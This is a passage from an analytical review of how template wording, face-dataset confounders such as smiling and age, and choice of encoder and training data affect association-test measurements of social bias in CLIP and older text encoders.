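A new template can flip the sign of d only by changing the text difference vector, which requires it to affect pleasant and unpleasant words differently. A template that added no meaning of its own would therefore not flip the sign. Researchers call such a template "semantically bleached", and most association tests on sentences assume that simple templates are close enough to this ideal.

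"Rewording" can mean several kinds of edit, which may affect the score differently. A prefix change replaces the opening phrase, so "a photo of a kind person" becomes "a picture of a kind person". A syntactic change rearranges the sentence, giving "this person is kind". A paraphrase replaces the concept word, such as "kind" with "caring". This changes the word being tested rather than the template, and the new word may have a different association for good reason.

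Template lists often mix these edits. The list Berg and colleagues used to evaluate their debiasing method included both "A photo of a {} person" and "This individual is {}". Those two differ in prefix, syntax and noun, so if they gave different scores, nobody could tell which edit caused the difference.

### Bleached templates in older text encoders

SEAT, the 2019 version of the test for whole sentences, uses bleached templates, which refer to something without describing it. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* includes templates such as "This is <word>." and "<word> is here." The aim was to capture what an encoder associates with the word itself, rather than with the contexts in which it usually appears in the training data.

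The researchers ran the same tests on single words and on bleached sentences in seven text encoders. The simplest averaged GloVe embeddings, and the most recent were ELMo, the original GPT and BERT. Two of the tests, about a double bind that women face at work, also had an unbleached version, whose sentences supply relevant context. In this double bind, colleagues may see women as less competent than men or, if they clearly succeed, as less likable. The "competent" test compares men's and women's names with words like "productive" and "ineffective". Its unbleached sentences include "John is an engineer." and "The engineer is competent." A positive score means men's names are closer to the favourable words.

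| Test and model | Single words | Bleached sentences | Unbleached sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent, BERT | −0.81 | 0.39 | 1.17 |
| Competent, GPT | −0.28 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Likable, BERT | −0.55 | −0.35 | 0.99 |
| Likable, GPT | 0.91 | −0.20 | −0.87 |

Of these twelve scores, only BERT's 1.17 was significant at the 0.01 level, and not after correction for the number of tests. The permutation test was one-sided, so no negative score could have counted as significant. Chance could also account for much of the change in scores, because with eight names on each side, random regroupings of the names give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The wording clearly changed the measured association, but these results are not good evidence that BERT has a real association in each direction.

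Across the six tests in the paper's main table, scores changed sign between versions in 8 of 18 cases for ELMo, GPT and BERT, and in none of 24 cases for the other four encoders. Those three models tended to have weaker associations, which change sign more easily. BERT's flower score was 0.22 for single words, compared with 1.50 for averaged GloVe embeddings.

Bleached sentences tended to give smaller effect sizes than single words, but the results were more significant because the tests had more items. SEAT put each name into eight bleached sentences and treated every sentence as a separate observation. Eight names per side became 64 sentences per side, which cuts the chance variation in d from about 0.5 to about 0.18. But eight sentences about John are hardly independent evidence, so the p-values for the sentence versions are lower than they should be.

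Other results made the researchers doubt the test itself. One test measures how strongly men and women are associated with mathematics or the arts, and another does the same for science or the arts. The two should give similar results, and with averaged GloVe embeddings they roughly did. But with bleached sentences in BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. In GPT it was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.

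May and colleagues offered two explanations. The templates may not be as bleached as they seem, because some are more common than others in ordinary text and each interacts with the word inside it. Alternatively, cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how similar two sentences are to these encoders. The second explanation also covers the odd results for single words, which have no template. It is less convincing for CLIP, because CLIP's training directly adjusted the image-sentence similarities that the test uses. The first explanation applies to CLIP just as well.

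In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested the first explanation on BERT-style models. They drew 20 random subsets of ten stereotypically female jobs and 20 of ten stereotypically male jobs, then measured gender bias on each subset with each template. If the templates were bleached, their scores should rank the subsets similarly, but the correlations between templates were often very weak and sometimes negative. The scores from "There is the _" and "The _ is there." had a slight negative correlation, even though the two templates contain the same words.

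They also compared the words the model predicted for the gap in each template. Over gendered words, the SEAT templates differed from "This is the _" by only 0.05 to 0.22 nats, a unit of information, while "The _ is an engineer." differed by 1.49. The bleached templates were therefore much closer to neutral than the unbleached one, but their bias scores still disagreed.

In this experiment, two templates could both find a bias towards men in every subset and still have a low correlation, because they could disagree about which subsets have the most bias. Random subsets of the same job list may also differ little in their real bias, in which case noise would dominate the comparison.

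Scores from different templates agreed better when Delobelle and colleagues used BERT's embedding of the target word instead of its embedding of the whole sentence. This remedy does not apply to CLIP, because CLIP's training matched images only with the embedding of the whole text.

### Edits that keep the meaning

Bleached templates are short and artificial, but fuller sentences can also give unstable results. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, found this in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They took unbleached templates from earlier bias benchmarks and edited them by hand, for instance by changing the tense, switching from active to passive or substituting a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the edits and kept those that a majority approved.

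Across four tasks, measured bias moved by anything from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Both figures hide a change of direction.

The 81% comes from a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about a doctor buying something doesn't reveal the doctor's gender, so the right verdict on "The man bought it" is "neutral". The gap between women and men in the average probability of that verdict was −0.037 with the original template and averaged 0.007 over the edited ones, so it shrank by 81% in magnitude but also changed sign. The gap in the share of neutral verdicts went from −0.114 to 0.175 when the sentence changed from active to passive.

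The 162% comes from a fill-in-the-blank task. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE].", RoBERTa linked 21% of negative traits more with men than with women. The average over the edited templates was 55%. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure from 21% to 71%, while changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%.

Reversals were rare in a third task, which scored the sentiment of sentences. Of 40 edited templates, 13 changed the statistical conclusion, but only one reversed it, from favouring men to favouring women. With most of the other 12, the difference was no longer significant.

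Rewording can also change which model looks more biased. In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) made similar edits to two benchmarks. On one, a SpanBERT model looked less biased than a small UnifiedQA model when both were tested with the original sentences, but more biased after an adjective was added before the occupation. The same edit raised some models' scores and lowered others', so testing every model with the same template does not guarantee a fair comparison.

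These results come from older language models, none of which processes images. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) ran a similar check on two current chat models, which rated places on traits such as the residents' intelligence. It tried a reworded preamble, paraphrased topics, a coarser rating scale and a reversed scale. Neither model showed less bias with the original wording than with the others, which is evidence against the idea that developers had tuned them to one template. For GPT-6 Luna, changing the template mainly changed how often the model refused to answer. When the places appeared as coordinates, refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% with the original template to 61% with the reversed scale. CLIP produces embeddings rather than answers, so this result has little direct bearing on it, but it suggests that newer models are still sensitive to templates.

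### The blank template in CLIP

Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP templates without a trait word, using sentences such as "a photo of a person" and 100 synthetic faces from each of six groups. Asian women's faces had significantly higher similarity to these sentences than any other group's, and Black men's had significantly lower similarity. The template is therefore not neutral between groups even before anyone adds a trait.

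That difference matters less for the standard d, because anything that every prompt shares largely cancels. A change of template can flip the sign of d only if its effect varies from word to word.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, provide evidence of such an interaction, though for objects rather than traits. They classified images from eleven datasets with bare labels such as "cat" and then with "a photo of a cat". The template raised average accuracy from 62.12% to 64.00%. According to the paper's text, accuracy rose on every dataset, but its table shows losses on two. An average of 4.93% of the images went from right to wrong, so another 6.81% must have gone from wrong to right to produce the net gain. The template therefore changed whether the answer was correct for nearly 12% of images.

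Zhang and colleagues blame the similarity between each image and the blank template, which tends to raise that image's similarity to every full prompt. But an equal rise for every label would not change which label scores highest, so when the answer changes, the template must have moved some labels' embeddings differently from others. Similar unequal movement between pleasant and unpleasant words would change d. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9 between blank-template similarity and accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They calculated it from groups of 400 images, and averaging within groups usually makes a correlation look much stronger than it is for single images.

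### Why search results can stay stable while d flips

Most evidence on how rewording affects CLIP comes from image search rather than association tests. *PRSM* found that search results were fairly stable when the prefix changed and less stable when attributes were paraphrased. About 79 of the top 100 results stayed in place when the prefix was dropped, compared with 89 when it was swapped for another. The attributes included demographic words such as "young" and "female", so the paraphrase results are only a rough guide to what happens when "honest" or "kind" is paraphrased.

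The same paper reports correlations of only 0.02 to 0.03 between the full rankings, which would mean that the order of the images after a paraphrase is almost unrelated to the order before it. This is hard to reconcile with the 93% overlap in the top 1,000 after a prefix swap. The low correlations would make sense if the calculation had correlated lists of image numbers in ranked order instead of the rank of each image. The paper doesn't make clear whether this happened, so the overlap figures are safer to rely on.

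Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested a wider range of edits on seven CLIP-type models, using 190 video-search queries and about a million video frames. Typos, punctuation and changes of case altered the results least, although even an added full stop had some effect. Paraphrases and synonyms altered them far more, as did cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords. Shuffling the words that remained after a cut made less difference than the cut itself, which suggests that these models are only weakly sensitive to word order. If the same holds for bias prompts, a template that introduces new words should change the score more than one that only rearranges the existing words.

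This is consistent with the sign reversals that Berg and colleagues found. A search compares individual photographs for one prompt, while d compares the averages of two groups across two sets of prompts. The differences between those averages are much smaller than the differences between individual photographs.

Suppose the numerator of d is +0.0005 (the numbers here are invented, but about the right size for CLIP). A new template makes men's faces 0.0005 less similar to the pleasant prompts, relative to women's, and 0.0005 more similar to the unpleasant ones. The numerator is now −0.0005, so d has changed sign. But individual faces vary in their similarity to a prompt by about 0.0125, and a shift of 0.0005 is only 4% of that. If the similarities follow a bell curve and a search with a pleasant prompt covers 5,000 men and 5,000 women, a top 100 that began with 50 men would now have about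 47, which someone looking at the results would probably not notice.

Search results can also change while d stays the same. If a template added the same vector to every prompt, some photographs would become better matches than others and the search results would change, but the shift would cancel out of d, at least before rescaling. The stability of search results is therefore poor evidence about the stability of d.

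### Averaging over templates

The usual response to template sensitivity is to average over several templates, which makes CLIP a better classifier. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found that the average also beat each individual template in the newer SigLIP 2. The practice is still standard, and *Clipstral* (2026) uses the same 80 templates that OpenAI's researchers published in 2021. *MedP-CLIP* (2026), which adapts CLIP to medical images, found that averaging did not always match the best single template but gave more consistent results than relying on one.

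Researchers can check whether averaging over templates makes a model more accurate at classification, because classification has correct answers, but a bias test has no correct d to compare the average with. If two templates give different scores, the average will lie between them, but the tester has no independent reason to think the true value does too.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026) reports a case where averaging seems to have done harm. The task was grounding, or finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes. An object detector marked every person in 263 photographs, seven per photograph on average, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 version selected the region that best matched a prompt. "A person" and "a human" produced different selections in 17% of the photographs. Across all six prompts, CLIP selected an average of 2.11 different regions per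 photograph.

The second figure overstates the problem because the six prompts included "a woman", "people" and "a boy with a hat", for which an accurate model would often choose different regions. Most people would treat only "a person" and "a human" as interchangeable.

Deka and colleagues then asked whether prompts with similar embeddings led to the same choices. Embedding similarity explained 34% of the variance in disagreement (r = −0.58). From this they concluded that most of the instability comes from choosing a single winning region. When two regions have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the prompt can switch the winner.

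The mechanism is sound, but the 34% is very uncertain because it rests on 15 pairs made from six prompts. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% range for the variance explained would be about 1% to 71%. Going by the rounded values in the paper's table, leaving out the pair "a person" and "a human" lowers the figure to about 20%. Tran and Rossetto used far more queries and found a strong link between how far a query moved in the text space and how much its results changed. Their measure compares whole rankings, so it doesn't depend on a single top result.

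When Deka and colleagues averaged each region's scores over the six prompts, the top-scoring region was sometimes part of an object or a piece of background, even though a single prompt had correctly picked out a person. They argue that averaging favours regions that match every prompt moderately well over regions that match a few prompts closely. They support this with example pictures but did not score the averaged choices against the correct regions, so it is unclear how often averaging hurt or whether it hurt overall. The prompts also described different people, such as "a woman" and "a boy with a hat", so averaging them is a harsher test than averaging two wordings of the same description.

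This is weak evidence against averaging templates in a bias test, because an association test doesn't choose one photograph. Its numerator changes smoothly as the prompts change. Before rescaling, the numerator for averaged embeddings is the average of the separate numerators. If the separate numerators were scattered at random around a common value, averaging nine of them would cut the scatter to a third. However, the sign of the result can change abruptly, as a choice of photograph can. If the average is close to zero, adding or dropping one template may flip the sign.

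Differences between prompts may be real, and averaging can hide them. The two opposite scores that *ML-EAT* obtained for CLIP, 1.05 and −1.20, average about −0.08, which looks like no bias. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) found a milder case in BERT-large, an older language model. For the trait of empathy, the model's score was 2.49 with templates that the paper calls indirect and 0.07 with direct ones. Combining the two groups gave 0.99, which describes neither.

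The result also depends on what the tester averages. In the previous section's worked example, d was +0.82 for one template and −1.41 for the other. Averaging the two effect sizes gives −0.30, a small bias in favour of women. Averaging each word's association over the two templates before calculating d gives exactly zero, because the numerators were +0.001 and −0.001. The second template had a smaller standard deviation, which made its effect size larger in magnitude, so the two effect sizes don't cancel.

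Some tests, such as SEAT, instead pool the sentences and count each one separately. This gives the same numerator as averaging the associations, but it adds the variation between templates to the denominator, so d tends to be smaller. The description "averaged over templates" is therefore not enough on its own to reproduce a paper's score.

An average across templates is still a better basis for a claim about CLIP than the score from one arbitrary template, provided that the separate scores are reported beside it. But averaging can't correct for photographs that skew the image difference vector, because every template in a test uses the same photographs.

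## Why two face datasets can give opposite answers

Photographs labelled as men and photographs labelled as women usually differ in more than gender. In one dataset, the women may smile more or the men may be older, and the portraits may differ in pose, lighting, cropping and background. Such a difference is a confounder if it also affects the bias score, because the resulting gap looks like an effect of gender. The image difference vector is the men's mean embedding minus the women's, so it includes every such difference.

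### How a confounder can flip the sign

Assume, as a simplification, that each feature of a photograph shifts its embedding by a fixed vector, whatever else the picture shows. Then

$$g = u + \sum_k \delta_k v_k$$

Here u is the part due to gender alone, v<sub>k</sub> is the shift from feature k, and δ<sub>k</sub> is the men's average amount of that feature minus the women's. The numerator of d becomes

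$$t\cdot g = t\cdot u + \sum_k \delta_k\,(t\cdot v_k)$$

For a given template and encoder, only the δ<sub>k</sub> vary between datasets. Under this model, gender itself can't explain why Berg and colleagues found opposite signs on FairFace and UTKFace. Unless the cause is sampling error or wrong labels, it must be something else in the photographs.

Small differences between the photos of men and women would be enough to reverse the sign of the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gender alone contributes +0.0005 to the numerator, and that a smile raises a face's similarity to the pleasant prompts, relative to the unpleasant ones, by 0.004. If 50% of the men and 60% of the women smile, smiling contributes −0.0004 and the total is +0.0001. If 40% of the men and 65% of the women smile, smiling contributes −0.0010 and the total is −0.0005.

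Equal numbers of men and women don't prevent this, because the women can still smile more often.

### FairFace and UTKFace compared

Berg and colleagues noted that the two datasets differ in lighting, colour quality and the angle of the portraits. These differences alone cannot explain the opposite signs, because anything that affects men's and women's pictures equally cancels out. On the simple model, the gap between men and women on some feature has to differ between the datasets. This is hard to check because, although both datasets have labels for age, gender and race, neither has labels for facial expression or controls pose or lighting.

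Age is easier to control for because the datasets include age labels. Hausladen and colleagues left out people under 20 and some racial groups, which cut FairFace to 38,744 pictures and UTKFace from 23,708 to 14,630. The 2022 experiment used all of UTKFace, so any age difference between its male and female photographs affected the score.

Cropping determines how much clothing and background the encoder receives. UTKFace's pictures are tightly cropped. When Hausladen and colleagues prepared synthetic faces for comparison, they trimmed each picture from 512 to 432 pixels per side to match UTKFace's style, which removed nearly 30% of the area.

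CLIP responds differently to FairFace and UTKFace even when the sentences stay the same. Hausladen and colleagues compared each photograph with a neutral sentence, such as "a photo of a person", and with one that also named the person's gender. On FairFace, the sentence naming the gender fitted better for essentially every photograph. On UTKFace, the neutral sentence fitted better for 21% of the men and 12% of the women. On the synthetic faces, it fitted better for 3% of the men and 7% of the women, so women had the higher figure there.

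In the same comparison for race, the neutral sentence beat "a photo of a white person" for 54% of White faces on FairFace but only 33% on UTKFace. The UTKFace result conflicts with Hausladen and colleagues' description of the neutral sentence as the preferred one in all three datasets.

### Changing one feature at a time

Real photographs can't show the effect of a smile alone, because people who smile may also differ in other ways. Hausladen and colleagues therefore used a dataset they call CausalFace, made up of 18,000 synthetic faces that Hao Liang and colleagues had generated with a GAN. Liang's team started with 100 random faces and made six versions of each, a man and a woman in each of three racial groups (Asian, Black and White), keeping everything else as similar as possible. They then changed one feature of each version at a time, making nine changes to age, nine to smiling, seven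 to lighting and four to head pose. Nine people rated each attribute of each picture, and their ratings suggested that the edits worked equally well in all six groups.

Hausladen and colleagues ran these faces through CLIP's ViT-B/32 version. Their concept words came from two psychological theories of how people judge one another, and formed eight lists of four to six adjectives. The lists covered warmth, competence, high and low agency (such as "powerful" and "powerless"), progressive and conservative beliefs, and positive and negative communion (such as "sincere" and "dishonest"). They put each adjective into four templates and averaged the similarities:

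- "A photo of a {} person."
- "A {} person."
- "This is a {} person."
- "Cropped face photo of a {} person."

To compare the features, the researchers drew random pairs of pictures that differed in only one feature and recorded the difference between their similarity scores. They repeated this 1,000 times for each list. Switching to a different starting face of the same race and gender changed the scores most. Smiling changed them more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age.

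This ranking partly reflects how much the dataset varies each feature, and there is no common unit for comparing a broader smile with a twenty-year increase in age. The test found no significant difference between the effects of lighting and age (p = 0.06), but that doesn't show the effects are equal.

Differences between faces can strongly affect the results for single pictures but have little effect on a comparison of men and women, because they mostly average out over thousands of faces if they are unrelated to gender. Smiling doesn't average out if women smile more often than men in the photographs. Hausladen and colleagues raise that possibility for FairFace and UTKFace but don't measure how often men and women smile in either dataset.

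### Why smiling is the bigger worry for a two-set score

The two-set score subtracts similarity to unpleasant prompts from similarity to pleasant ones, so a feature changes the score only if it affects the two similarities differently. Hausladen and colleagues varied each feature and calculated the correlation between similarities to opposite lists of prompts. A correlation near 1 means that the two similarities rose and fell together, and one near −1 means that one rose as the other fell.

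| Opposite lists | Smiling | Lighting | Pose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High and low agency | −0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Positive and negative communion | −0.54 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Progressive and conservative beliefs | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Changes in lighting and pose moved the scores for the favourable and unfavourable word lists in the same direction. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that these features mainly affect how "legible" a face is to CLIP, rather than which traits CLIP associates with it. Much of their effect should cancel in a two-set score, but perhaps not all of it, because correlated scores don't necessarily change by the same amount.

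Smiling tended to raise one side and lower the other, so subtracting one side from the other adds the two effects together. The average correlation for smiling is about −0.77 without the lists on beliefs, which don't contrast good traits with bad ones. The paper's average, which includes those lists, is −0.21. The figure for communion is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.11), and all of these correlations use averages over many faces, which makes the pattern look neater than it would for single pictures. Still, of the three features, smiling seems the most likely to reverse a score for pleasant and unpleasant words.

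Smiling also affects groups differently, which contradicts the simple model's assumption of fixed shifts. More smiling made men's faces less similar to words like "dishonest" and "threatening", but made Asian and Black women's faces more similar to them. Black women's faces had the lowest similarity to competence words of any group when they smiled least, and the highest when they smiled most.

The size of a gender gap can therefore depend on how much everyone is smiling. Even if men and women smile equally often within each dataset, two datasets could disagree because people smile more in one than in the other. Age can also change the gap. Similarity to competence words fell with age for White and Black women but stayed roughly level for men, so a dataset of older faces would show a different gap from one of younger faces.

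### The scores on three sets of faces

Hausladen and colleagues also computed single-category scores for the synthetic faces and the two real datasets. A positive score means the first group's faces are more similar to the trait sentences.

| Comparison | Synthetic faces | FairFace | UTKFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men and women | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.36 |
| White and Black | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
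| Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Asian and White | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

No score changed sign between datasets, but the gender score was more than four times as large on UTKFace as on FairFace. No race score varied by more than a factor of 1.5. The gender score also varied more in absolute terms, by 0.28 across the three datasets, twice as much as any race score, so its large ratio is not only an effect of small numbers. The gender score may vary more because the datasets differ more in how they portray men and women than in how they portray racial groups.

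These figures do not replicate the 2022 experiment, because the words, the averaging and the formula all differ. Berg and colleagues contrasted pleasant adjectives with unpleasant ones in one template at a time. The single-category scores have no such contrast and are averages over the four templates and all eight lists, of which four are favourable, two are unfavourable and two concern beliefs.

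The single-category formula divides by the variation between faces, which affects which dataset looks unusual. The scores on FairFace agree with those on the synthetic faces, and UTKFace is the outlier, which is how Hausladen and colleagues describe them. But on the synthetic faces, average similarity to the favourable words is 0.0026 higher for women than for men, exactly halfway between the gaps on FairFace and UTKFace. The two comparisons don't cover the same words, so they needn't agree, but the scores alone are not a good reason to trust FairFace over UTKFace.

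### Subtracting a neutral prompt

The blank template "a photo of a person" fits some groups better than others, but part of the variation in how well it fits faces has nothing to do with race or gender. When Hausladen and colleagues compared faces that came from the same starting face but belonged to different groups, the faces' similarities to the template correlated at 0.26 to 0.66. Such faces share features such as background, hairstyle and face shape, which probably affect the score too.

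Their correction subtracts each face's similarity to the neutral sentence. If n is the embedding of the neutral sentence, the association of prompt w becomes

$$s'(w) = w\cdot g - n\cdot g = (w-n)\cdot g$$

This can change the sign of a single-category score, as the following invented similarities show.

| Sentence | Men | Women | Men minus women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A photo of a person" | 0.230 | 0.235 | −0.005 |
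| "A photo of a kind person" | 0.220 | 0.224 | −0.004 |
| The same, after subtraction | −0.010 | −0.011 | +0.001 |
| "A photo of a cruel person" | 0.215 | 0.220 | −0.005 |
| The same, after subtraction | −0.015 | −0.015 | 0.000 |

Before the subtraction, women's faces are closer to "kind". Afterwards men's are, because "kind" lowers men's similarity slightly less than it lowers women's.

The two-set score doesn't change. Its numerator is the association of "kind" minus that of "cruel", which is +0.001 both before and after the correction. The correction subtracts the same number, n·g, from every prompt's association, so it cancels in the difference. This also holds when a test averages each word over several templates, provided that every word appears in every template. If a test counts each sentence as a separate item, the numerator still doesn't change, but the denominator can, because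 each template has its own neutral sentence.

The correction therefore can't explain or repair the 2022 reversals, but it may matter for the gender scores of −0.11, −0.08 and −0.36. The formula Hausladen and colleagues give for these scores uses uncorrected similarities. On the synthetic faces, the neutral sentence matches Asian women better than Black men, which would lower an uncorrected score for men compared with women. A corrected score could be closer to zero or positive.

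Even for single-category scores, the correction doesn't remove every effect of the photograph. Uncorrected similarities were highest for faces looking straight at the camera. After the subtraction, they were highest for faces turned to the side, because turning away reduced similarity to the neutral sentence more than similarity to the trait sentences. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of smiling, which differs from trait to trait.

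### Objects and backgrounds in wider scenes

Photographs that show more than a face have more room for confounders. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* examines COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, four collections of everyday scenes used to measure gender bias. The researchers first trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from one feature of the picture, such as a list of the objects in it or the background with the person blacked out. Each collection had equal numbers of men and women, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time.

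They then altered one feature at a time and measured how much the bias score changed. For CLIP and similar models, the score was MaxSkew, which reflects how far the more common gender exceeds its fair share of the top 1,000 search results. The table gives the range across the four collections and, for the last column, five models. The weak edits slightly shifted the hue, slightly changed the brightness, blacked out 10% of the objects or slightly blurred the background.

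| Feature | Correct guesses of gender | Change in bias score after a weak edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 71–81% | 3–22% |
| Background | 58–66% | 4–43% |
| Colour | 56–68% | 0.5–1.2% |
| Lighting | 50–60% | 0.4–3% |

The researchers also tested generative models, which answer questions about a picture, such as "Is this person selfish?" The bias score is the share of "Yes" answers for men minus the share for women. Blurring the background again caused the largest change from a weak edit, 175%. Masking 10% of the objects changed the score by up to 49%.

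A score that changes by 175% has either grown to 2.75 times its original size or changed sign and kept three quarters of its size. The published percentages omit the direction of the change, so they don't show which happened. They can also make small changes look large. The researchers excluded cases where the original score was below 0.005, but for a score just above that limit, a 175% change is less than one percentage point of "Yes" answers.

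In one example, a weak blur pushed nine of SigLIP's top ten results for "A photo of an unkind person" out of the top ten. Masking objects in FACET moved Qwen2-VL, a generative model, from the least biased of those tested to the second most biased.

The researchers attribute these changes to confounding, and argue that editing a feature has little effect on the score unless the feature is linked to gender. Across the CLIP-like models, editing features that better predicted gender did tend to change scores more (r = 0.54). But their argument assumes that the edited pictures have the same overall mix of backgrounds as the originals, and blurring every background clearly breaks that assumption. A blur might change the score simply because it makes the person stand out more. The table also gives some reason to doubt their explanation, because colour and background predicted gender about equally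 well, yet a weak blur changed the scores far more than a weak hue shift. Some of that difference may come from the strength of the edits. But more blurring didn't always cause more change. For ViT-L/14 on COCO-gender, a weak blur changed the score by 15% and a strong one by 7%.

Lighting mattered little in the scene study but about as much as age in Hausladen and colleagues' synthetic faces. The two results are compatible because the scene study changed the brightness of men's and women's pictures in the same way, which should leave a ranking mostly intact, while their study compared single faces lit from different directions.

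The percentages from the scene study don't apply to FairFace or UTKFace, whose pictures contain few objects and much less background. The percentages also describe search rankings and written answers rather than association tests. But they show that details most people would ignore can change a measured gender bias by a large fraction.

### Can synthetic faces solve the problem?

A researcher can give synthetic male and female faces the same range of smiles, ages, poses and lighting. The gender score of −0.11 on such faces is therefore better evidence than either score from real photographs that the model responds to gender itself, although this score still lacks the neutral-prompt correction.

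The control is not perfect. Hausladen and colleagues found that smiling pictures differed slightly in brightness from the others, and correcting for this made only a minor difference to the similarities. They left other differences uncorrected. Brightness differed by up to about 4% between the men's and women's pictures, with slightly darker backgrounds for women and slightly darker clothing for men. Among the racial groups, Asian faces had the lightest backgrounds and White faces the darkest. The faces also show only the generator's version of a typical man or woman, which may itself be a stereotype. For similar reasons, *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* uses simple edits such as blurring instead of a generative model.

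Hausladen and colleagues defend the synthetic faces by showing that several bias measures give similar results on them and on real photographs. But they also warn that uncontrolled photographs can lead to wrong conclusions about bias. If the real datasets are unreliable, agreement with them is weak support for the synthetic faces, and the overall scores could match only because differences happen to cancel.

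They also write that demographic biases are no longer apparent in the real datasets, which is too strong. The score for Asian compared with Black faces was 0.68 on the synthetic set and still 0.64 and 0.60 on the real ones. Finer detail did disappear, such as the distinct way in which scores for Black women changed with age. Noise in the real photographs may have hidden this detail, as they suggest, or it may be specific to the generated faces. The synthetic results look tidier partly because the same 100 starting faces appear in every group and at every age, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

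In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try a compromise by editing only the faces in real photographs. A more direct way to check why FairFace and UTKFace give opposite results would be to label expression, pose and lighting in both, select photos of men and women that match on all three, and recompute the scores with the original templates. If the scores then had the same sign, those features would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

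Matching faces requires deciding which features to match. The largest brightness differences between the synthetic men and women were around the hair and beard, and Hausladen and colleagues treated these as part of gender rather than as confounders. That is reasonable, but a researcher studying how CLIP treats men and women with the same haircut would have to remove some of these differences. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* warns against over-adjustment, in which removing everything that goes with gender also removes real information about it. Two careful researchers could therefore choose different features to match and get different scores from the same encoder.

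## How much depends on the encoder and its training data

Swapping one version of CLIP for another changes both the text difference vector and the image difference vector. The versions may differ in architecture (the type of network), size (the number of adjustable parameters) and training data. OpenAI trained RN50 and ViT-B/32 on the same images, but they have different architectures. The open-source project OpenCLIP publishes CLIP-type models, including a ViT-B/32 with the same architecture as OpenAI's but different training data.

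Many comparisons mix these factors. For example, ViT-L/14 is larger than ViT-B/32 and also cuts each image into smaller patches. Even models that match on all three factors usually differ in their random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of the training examples.

### Why encoders need not share directions

CLIP's training compares images and texts only within one model. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating all of a model's image and text embeddings together changes none of those comparisons. Training therefore favours no particular orientation, so the direction from "cruel" to "kind" in one model may have no relation to that direction in another. In the paper's experiments, the average cosine similarity between independently trained models' embeddings of the same pet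 photographs was close to zero.

A single rotation removed most of this difference. The similarity rose to about 0.8 to 0.9 after Gupta and colleagues rotated one model's embeddings and corrected for a constant offset. They fitted the rotation to images alone, but it also brought the two models' text embeddings much closer together.

A rotation cannot change an association score. If Q is the rotation, then

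$$(Qt)\cdot(Qg) = t\cdot g$$

and the same holds for the association of every prompt, so d stays the same. A constant offset cancels too, at least before rescaling. Only the mismatch that remains after the rotation can make two encoders disagree.

The similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 compare whole embeddings of single photographs, so they don't measure how large that mismatch is for gender and pleasantness. The researchers also added the second model's average embedding back before the comparison, which tends to raise the similarities. An association test depends on the angle between two difference vectors, and if they are almost perpendicular, a mismatch of a few degrees can flip the sign of the result.

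Gupta and colleagues also proved that ideally trained models would score image-text pairs identically, apart from an added constant, even if their training sets differed, and so would give the same d. The proof assumes that each dataset's makers selected images and captions independently of each other. LAION, a family of public datasets used to train many OpenCLIP models, does not meet this condition because its makers used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to discard pairs whose image and caption matched poorly. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a LAION model and an OpenAI model will give the same d.

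### A comparison of 131 models

The largest study of how these factors relate to association scores is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, by Kshitish Ghate, Isaac Slaughter, Aylin Caliskan and two colleagues. They tested 131 CLIP models spanning 55 architectures, 26 training datasets and sizes from 102 million to 5 billion parameters.

Running 26 association tests on each model gave 3,406 effect sizes in total. The tests covered five topics: flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, race, gender, and age. Each test compared two groups with pleasant and unpleasant concepts. The tests used four formats: all text, all images, images of the groups with words for the concepts, and words for the groups with images for the concepts. A positive effect size meant that flowers, instruments, European Americans, women or young people were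 closer to the pleasant concepts. About 79% of the effect sizes were positive.

The researchers then used a mixed-effects regression to predict the scores from each model's architecture, parameter count, training dataset and dataset size. The regression estimates one effect per dataset or architecture across all the tests, but lets the baseline and the effects of parameter count and dataset size vary across the 20 combinations of topic and format. The researchers had to group the datasets and architectures into families because the regression did not converge with all the individual ones.

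The comparison dataset was Conceptual 12M, which has 12 million image-caption pairs and whose makers replaced people's names with a generic marker. The coefficients below show how much higher effect sizes were, on average, for models trained on other data.

| Training data | Contents | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFN | Pairs that a neural network selected from CommonPool | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
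| CommonPool | Up to 12.8 billion pairs from the web | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 400 million proprietary pairs | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | Up to 5 billion public pairs | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| YFCC15M | 15 million pairs from Flickr | 0.233 | 0.025 to 0.441 |

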